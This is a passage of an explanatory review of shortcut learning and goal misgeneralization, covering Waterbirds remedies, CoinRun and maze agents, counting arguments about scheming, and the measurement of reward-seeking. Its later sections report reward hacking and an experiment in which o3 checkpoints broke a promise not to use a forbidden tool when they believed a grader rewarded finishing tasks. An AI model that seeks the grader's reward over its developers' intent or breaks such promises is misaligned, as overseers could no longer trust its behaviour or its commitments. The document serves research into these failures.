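The seed's effect on a shortcut was clearer in language models. The group trained 100 versions of BERT, again varying only the seeds, to rate how similar two sentences are. Their ratings all matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then had the models compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a man or a woman. The correlation between the models' gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation was only 0.3 in some versions and 0.7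 in others.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these cases from ones in which the intended rule can't get the best i.i.d. score. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge cancerous, and their judgement may rest on information that isn't in the photograph. If so, a network that ignores the ink will score worse on an i.i.d. test than one that uses it. Training with a different random seed won't fix this, because training and testing both reward the shortcut.

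### What reduces shortcuts, and what it requires

Much of the research on remedies uses Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced it. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so a classifier that uses only the background scores 95% overall but 0% on birds whose background doesn't match their type. Researchers therefore divide the images into four groups, by bird and background, and report accuracy on the group where it is lowest.

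More varied data is the most direct remedy. In one experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, a network scored 38.4% on the worst group when every bird in the training data appeared on its usual background. The score rose to 73.8% when 95% of the birds did, and to 91.9% with an even split. Collecting such data requires knowing which feature to vary.

A small change to the training data can be enough to reduce a shortcut. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied Tülu 3, an open language model with public training data. About 250 of its training examples corrected false premises, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The model also learned to deny true premises, and told users that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. Removing such examples or adding questions about real inventions reduced the false denials, and the retrained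 models still rejected more than 90% of the false premises. But the researchers first had to build a search tool to find the pattern among some 940,000 training examples.

Training on many kinds of misleading cue may also help models ignore unfamiliar ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 kinds of misleading correlation from image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. The best of 15 models scored only 37.1%, though a test made from one model's errors will be hard for similar models. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples raised accuracy to 78.4%. According to the paper, this suggests that models can learn to ignore misleading cues in new situations.

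If the data can't be changed, training can give priority to the group with the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues minimise

min over θ of max over g of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P_g [ℓ(θ; (x, y))],

where θ stands for the network's weights, P_g for the distribution of examples in group g, and ℓ for the loss on one example. Standard training minimises the average loss instead, and the average can be low while one small group does badly.

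On its own, this change did little or nothing on two of the three datasets tested. Large networks can fit every training example, and then the loss is close to zero for every group, including the worst. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, and a network can memorise 56 pictures without learning to recognise waterbirds. The two-feature model cannot memorise examples in this way. A single example with label +1 and input (1, −5) would eventually turn its weights towards (1, 0), because those weights separate the examples by the widest margin.

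Sagawa and colleagues got much better results when they also kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, by stopping training early or penalising large weights heavily. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 91.4%, from 63.7% with standard training. The method needs a group label for every training example, though the labels can be imprecise. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender, the researchers replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with standard training.

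Last-layer retraining needs fewer labels. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network in the standard way, then replace the final layer, which weighs the features to produce an answer, with a new one fitted to a small set containing equal numbers of examples from each group. This works when the network has already learned the intended feature but gives it too little weight, which seems to be the case on Waterbirds. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background scored 94% on its worst group. However, that network was first trained on ImageNet, so it may have learned many of the features it used to recognize birds there.

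The table gives the accuracies that Kirichenko and colleagues report, including those for Just Train Twice. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as training one model, finding its mistakes, and giving those examples more weight when training a second. On MultiNLI, the shortcut is to treat a negation as a sign of contradiction.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | MultiNLI, worst group |
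|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 98.1% | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 93.3% | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Worst-group training | Training and validation sets | 93.5% | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 94.2% | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

On Waterbirds, every remedy lowers the average i.i.d. score, because the background helps classify images that resemble the training set. A developer who chose a model by that score would therefore pick the one that relies most on the background.

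Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but leaves the network susceptible to misleading correlations. The method also did little to reduce reliance on texture. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures with altered textures, its preference for shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such pictures produced a preference of 81.4%.

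Some newer methods use no group labels, even for tuning. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports that one such method achieves higher worst-group accuracy than Just Train Twice. The tests have changed less than the methods, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still uses ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA. Progress on these tests is therefore weak evidence about today's much larger models.

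### Does scale remove shortcuts?

For a time, larger vision models seemed to rely less on texture. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported that their model, more than five times the size of the largest earlier comparable model, came closer than any before it to the human balance between shape and texture. Scale had also helped in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments. A larger network first trained on 300 million images averaged 55.5% accuracy on the pixelated photographs, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. Its results still varied with the seed, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points on low-contrast images, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

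The evidence on shape is less secure than it looked, because the usual score counts only answers that match either the shape or the texture of a cue-conflict image. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. A rising score may only mean that a model has become worse at recognising textures. The gains from scale may still be real, but the score can't confirm that they are.

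Changing how networks are trained, as well as increasing size, can raise the score. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a training regime modelled on human visual development that used at most 1.5 million images. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks still mostly followed texture, but adding guidance from language during training moved them towards shape. Kim and colleagues' objection may apply to these results too, since both papers test networks on images whose shape and texture conflict.

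Larger models might plausibly rely less on shortcuts. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) finds that larger models learn rare tasks that smaller ones miss. The examples that contradict a shortcut are usually rare, so a larger model might learn more from them. However, the paper doesn't test shortcuts, and more capacity also makes it easier to memorise exceptions.

Evidence from language models is less encouraging. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that stronger misleading correlations reduced accuracy on factual questions at every model size tested, even in models trained to decline when unsure.

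Leading models of late 2025 had faults like those of Tülu 3. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 5+8=13. Murray and colleagues searched automatically for prompts that provoked such behaviour. Of the 75 prompts that each search returned, 52% drew an unwarranted contradiction from Haiku 4.5, 39% from the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 9% from Opus 4.5, the most capable. When they searched instead for prompts that made a model focus on a task and ignore the user's distress, the rates were 12% for Haiku, 91% for Sonnet and 39% for Opus. Because the search keeps the worst cases, these rates don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. They also can't separate the effect of model size from that of differences in training data.

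Longer reasoning, another kind of scale, can make a misleading feature more harmful. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models predicted students' grades from data that included misleading features. DeepSeek R1 and all the Claude models tested predicted less accurately when they reasoned for longer, while Qwen3-32B improved. With a few worked examples in the prompt, every model predicted more accurately at every reasoning length.

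## From wrong features to wrong goals: experiments with agents and the inner alignment argument

The models in the experiments so far give one answer per input. A reinforcement learning agent takes a series of actions. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more of it. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into actions.

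### A wrong goal despite a correct reward

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies cases where an agent still acts capably in new conditions but earns little of the reward R it was trained on, apparently because it is optimising a different reward, R′. The paper defines this as goal misgeneralization. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random shows only a capability failure.

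The formal version compares two explanations of the agent's path τ through its environment. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward R, and the other treats it as a "device" d that follows a fixed rule without aiming at anything:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d),

where η is the prior probability of each reward or device. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid, a policy that kept walking to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. A policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere had a probability of about 0.07. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so for their video games the researchers settled for naming a plausible proxy, a goal that matches the intended one in training but not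 elsewhere.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that covers any learning system. (This is Rohin Shah's group at DeepMind, not the group behind the simplicity bias experiments.) The definition adds the requirement that the system be able to achieve the intended goal in the new conditions, which the paper takes to mean that a little further tuning would get it to do so. In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully, was penalised repeatedly and did far worse than a random policy.

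In both definitions the reward is correct. In reward hacking, the reward is flawed and the agent scores well by exploiting the flaw, as the pinball network did. The 2020 shortcut article by Geirhos and colleagues discusses agents under the heading of reward hacking and gives the example of a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. A reward hacker scores high on the reward it trained on, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores low on that reward in the new conditions.

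Choosing the right objective is often called outer alignment, and getting the trained system to pursue it is called inner alignment. Much of the early discussion of inner alignment concerned mesa-optimization, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for when a trained model itself searches for ways to achieve an objective represented inside it. That objective may differ from the one its designers chose. Neither experimental paper claims to show mesa-optimization. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate it, and the definition of goal misgeneralization that Shah, Varma and colleagues use does not require a model to represent a goal at all.

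### The coin, the corner and the keys

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Software generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a few routes. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the right-hand end of every level during training, but in a random place during testing. The trained agent still avoided the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

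An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it anyway. To allow for this, the researchers worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin less often, so it may not have ignored the coin completely. When Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training algorithm, their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

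An agent that ran to the end of the level could have learned to move right or to head for the wall that had always stood next to the coin. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. The training algorithm also has a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, and its estimate was highest just before the wall. The critic and the policy that chose the agent's actions had therefore learned different proxies from the same correct reward.

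Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

The rule "move right and jump over whatever is in the way" explains the CoinRun agent's behaviour about as well as a goal does, and Morgan's Canon would favour the simpler rule. A maze experiment gives better evidence of a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner, even though each maze was new and required a different series of turns. A little variation in training also helped less than it did in CoinRun. The agent kept using location until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region around the corner, probably because heading for the corner still brought it close to the cheese.

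In a third game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in testing. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

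### Which proxy is simpler?

Langosco and colleagues also tested colour against shape. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, not counting mazes in which the red line blocked the way. That looks like evidence that colour is simpler than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. They noticed that shrinking the image to the agent's input size had made lines vanish about half of the time and gems about a fifth of the time. In a simpler maze without this flaw, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem.

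The way computers store colour probably explains this. A picture reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. If an agent has learned to find the yellow line in the green grid, a green line and a yellow gem both appear there, and the agent can choose by shape. If it has learned to use the red grid, only the gem appears. The choice of grid is arbitrary, and retraining with a different random seed can change it. Colour storage isn't the whole explanation, since the agents' preference between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in how they chose between the gem and the red line. There were also rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, just one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

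Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency, with shape usually outweighing colour. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as red crosses or black rings, then gave them choices between pairs of objects that had not appeared together in training. Most of the agents had trained on two goals in succession, and these agents continued to value features of the first goal even when the second goal had none of them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and the second goal's new feature less, which Brown and Young compare to gradient starvation. Reversing the order of the goals could significantly change the agents' final preferences.

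The three experiments used different shapes, colours and picture sizes, any of which might explain the disagreement. What is easy to learn depends on how the data encode the task, as with the units in the two-feature example. The claim that an agent will learn the simpler proxy is therefore of very little use for prediction until someone has measured simplicity in that setting. Such measurement can work, at least in a toy setting, where Brown and Young represented an agent's preferences by a few adjustable values and simulated how training would change them. Their method predicted the real agents' choices well, even for types of training sequence it had not been fitted to.

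They also gave each object a score, calculated from the agents' choices in much the way chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often for 89.7% of the pairs not used to fit them. Nothing in the training required such consistent preferences. An agent with a goal would have them, but so would a network that merely rated each object by its resemblance to the training goal, and that description would also fit a shortcut in a classifier.

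### The argument from shortcuts to goals

All these agents are tiny. The reason for expecting wrong goals in larger systems is a more general argument:

1. Several goals fit the training equally well, so the reward does not settle which one the system learns.
2. Inductive bias settles it instead.
3. The goal that inductive bias favours can be a proxy.
4. The system's skills survive a change of conditions in which the proxy and the intended goal come apart.

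Langosco and colleagues base the first step on underspecification, citing D'Amour and colleagues. They cite the 2020 shortcut article for the second and third steps, both for the expectation that a proxy will be easier to learn if it uses features that are simpler or that the model's inductive biases favour, and for the observation that networks may base their predictions on shortcuts. Support for the fourth step comes from the agent experiments, not from the shortcut literature, and the step requires training varied enough to produce robust skills.

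A small model by Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, makes the second step precise. Suppose a system contains several fixed policies, and uses policy i with probability w_i, earning an average reward r_i. Training adjusts a score η_i for each policy, where w_i is proportional to exp(η_i), at the rate

dη_i/dt = w_i · (r_i − r̄), with r̄ = Σ_j w_j r_j.

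Policies that earn less than the maximum disappear. If two policies both earn the maximum, the bracket is the same for both, so the one with the larger w_i gains faster. A correct reward therefore does not separate the intended goal from a proxy that scores equally well, and training widens whatever lead one of them had at the start. A proxy can also spread without appearing in the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of the actions, but a trait that merely correlated with good actions became more common during training.

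Barzdukas and colleagues then built a matching language model that answered either as "Alice", who solved questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, or as "Bob", who did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and lowered accuracy on B questions from 40% to zero, though the questions were identical apart from the label. The model had not lost the ability to answer the B questions. But the researchers had deliberately built both policies into the model, so the experiment shows that such a failure can happen and does not measure how often ordinary training causes it.

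### Is a shortcut already a wrong goal?

Researchers disagree about whether the shortcuts found in classifiers are examples of goal misgeneralization or only resemble it. Shah, Varma and colleagues list as an example the pneumonia network that learned to detect which hospital an X-ray came from. They say only that one can interpret the intended goal as "detect pneumonia" and the misgeneralized goal as "detect hospital". Barzdukas and colleagues write in their introduction that shortcut learning can be viewed as a capability failure, but they do not argue for this view.

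The definition by Shah, Varma and colleagues makes this testable by experiment. If a little tuning would make the network good at finding pneumonia in a new hospital, it already had the ability but was using it for something else. If not, it had never properly learned to find pneumonia, and the failure is a lack of capability. Nobody ran this test on the pneumonia network. On Waterbirds, retraining only the last layer restored most of the accuracy on the worst group, which favours the first explanation. Networks that have learned almost nothing about the intended feature, as with some of the stacked pictures, fit the second.

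Even where the first reading holds, "goal" means less for a classifier than for an agent. The CoinRun agent's skill at dodging enemies is visible whether or not it pursues the coin. A classifier shows no comparable skill, and Langosco and colleagues say that capability and goal are hard to disentangle in supervised learning. The distinction between capability and goal matters because an agent that has broken down mostly causes accidents, whereas one that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes. Shortcut research is good evidence that training on correct labels can produce a consistent wrong rule, but much weaker evidence that a system will plan and overcome obstacles to follow that rule.

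### How likely is it?

Shah, Varma and colleagues admit that many of their examples were designed to show goal misgeneralization and so reveal little about how likely it is. The agent that followed the bad guide is an exception, because it came from a project with another purpose. They also suggest InstructGPT as a possible example, a language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting despite training meant to make it harmless. But its human raters had been told to put helpfulness first, so the training signal may have favoured such answers, in which case this isn't goal misgeneralization. Shah, Varma and colleagues propose measuring what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause a wrong goal when they are changed.

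Some writers have tried to fill the gap with a counting argument. In the general form given in *Counting arguments in AI safety*, if a space holds many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely. In the AI version, the Xs are the many goals that would score well in training but differ from the intended one. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue against a version about scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from its developers. They object that the same reasoning would predict that networks never generalise, because far more of the rules that fit the training data fail on new examples than succeed. Networks do generalise, so counting the possible rules must be a bad guide to which one training finds.

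Some reply that networks generalise because researchers searched for methods that prevent overfitting, and that nobody has yet found equivalent methods for preventing scheming. Others concede that treating every goal as equally likely was never reasonable, and that counting goals provides weak evidence at best.

The objection is correct about rules that merely memorise, since success on an i.i.d. test shows that training avoids them. But that success doesn't show which of the remaining rules training prefers, and shortcuts are by definition among them. The four-step argument also doesn't depend on counting, because its second step rests on inductive bias. The objection does show that a wrong goal isn't likely merely because many goals fit the training data. CoinRun illustrates both the risk of shortcuts and the limits of counting. The agent learned a proxy when the coin never moved, yet placing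 the coin randomly in 2% of levels was usually enough to correct this, even though countless strange goals would still have fitted the training data.

### Varied training and reward-seeking

More varied training is the natural remedy, as it was for shortcuts. In another experiment by Shah, Varma and colleagues, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters were gone, but agents trained on 100-step games did not. It is hard to foresee what needs to vary, because many things stay the same throughout any training, such as the absence of a pandemic.

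Varying the training environments removes proxies that work in only some of them. But finding out what the grader (the process that scores the model's outputs) will reward, and doing that, is a proxy that works in all of them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking with the example of a model that could cheat on a programming test but refrains because it expects a grader to catch it. That model behaves as intended for the wrong reason. If the grader is always right, the model will get full marks throughout training, and its goal will become apparent only where nobody is grading.

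Varied training may even encourage reward-seeking. Suppose a model gets 1,000 training updates. If all of them come from one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced as often as a general strategy. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick gets about ten updates, while a strategy that works everywhere can still benefit from all 1,000. The toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the hypothesis that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate, even if it is very rare at the start. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that, for this to happen, reward-seeking must transfer between environments more easily than the model can learn the local skills. Such arguments are still mostly qualitative. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make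 a trait more common, so that researchers can compare and test them.

Ordinary tests cannot detect a reward-seeker, because it behaves just like a well-aligned model whenever the grader wants what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore separated the two by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred some feature f and the developers preferred its opposite, and for the other copy they said the reverse. The measure is

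grader gap = rate of f (grader wants f) − rate of f (developers want f).

A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap, and one that follows its developers has a negative gap.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The companion paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the gap between the two rates also grew during training on average across 14 coding tests, though the amount varied by test. Comparisons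 between authorities other than the grader changed little, so the late versions had not simply become more obedient to whatever the documents said.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. It is also unclear whether variety contributed to the rise in o3, because Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later stages of one run, and longer training alone could have produced the rise. Testing the hypothesis about variety would take several runs with the same amount of compute but different numbers of environments.
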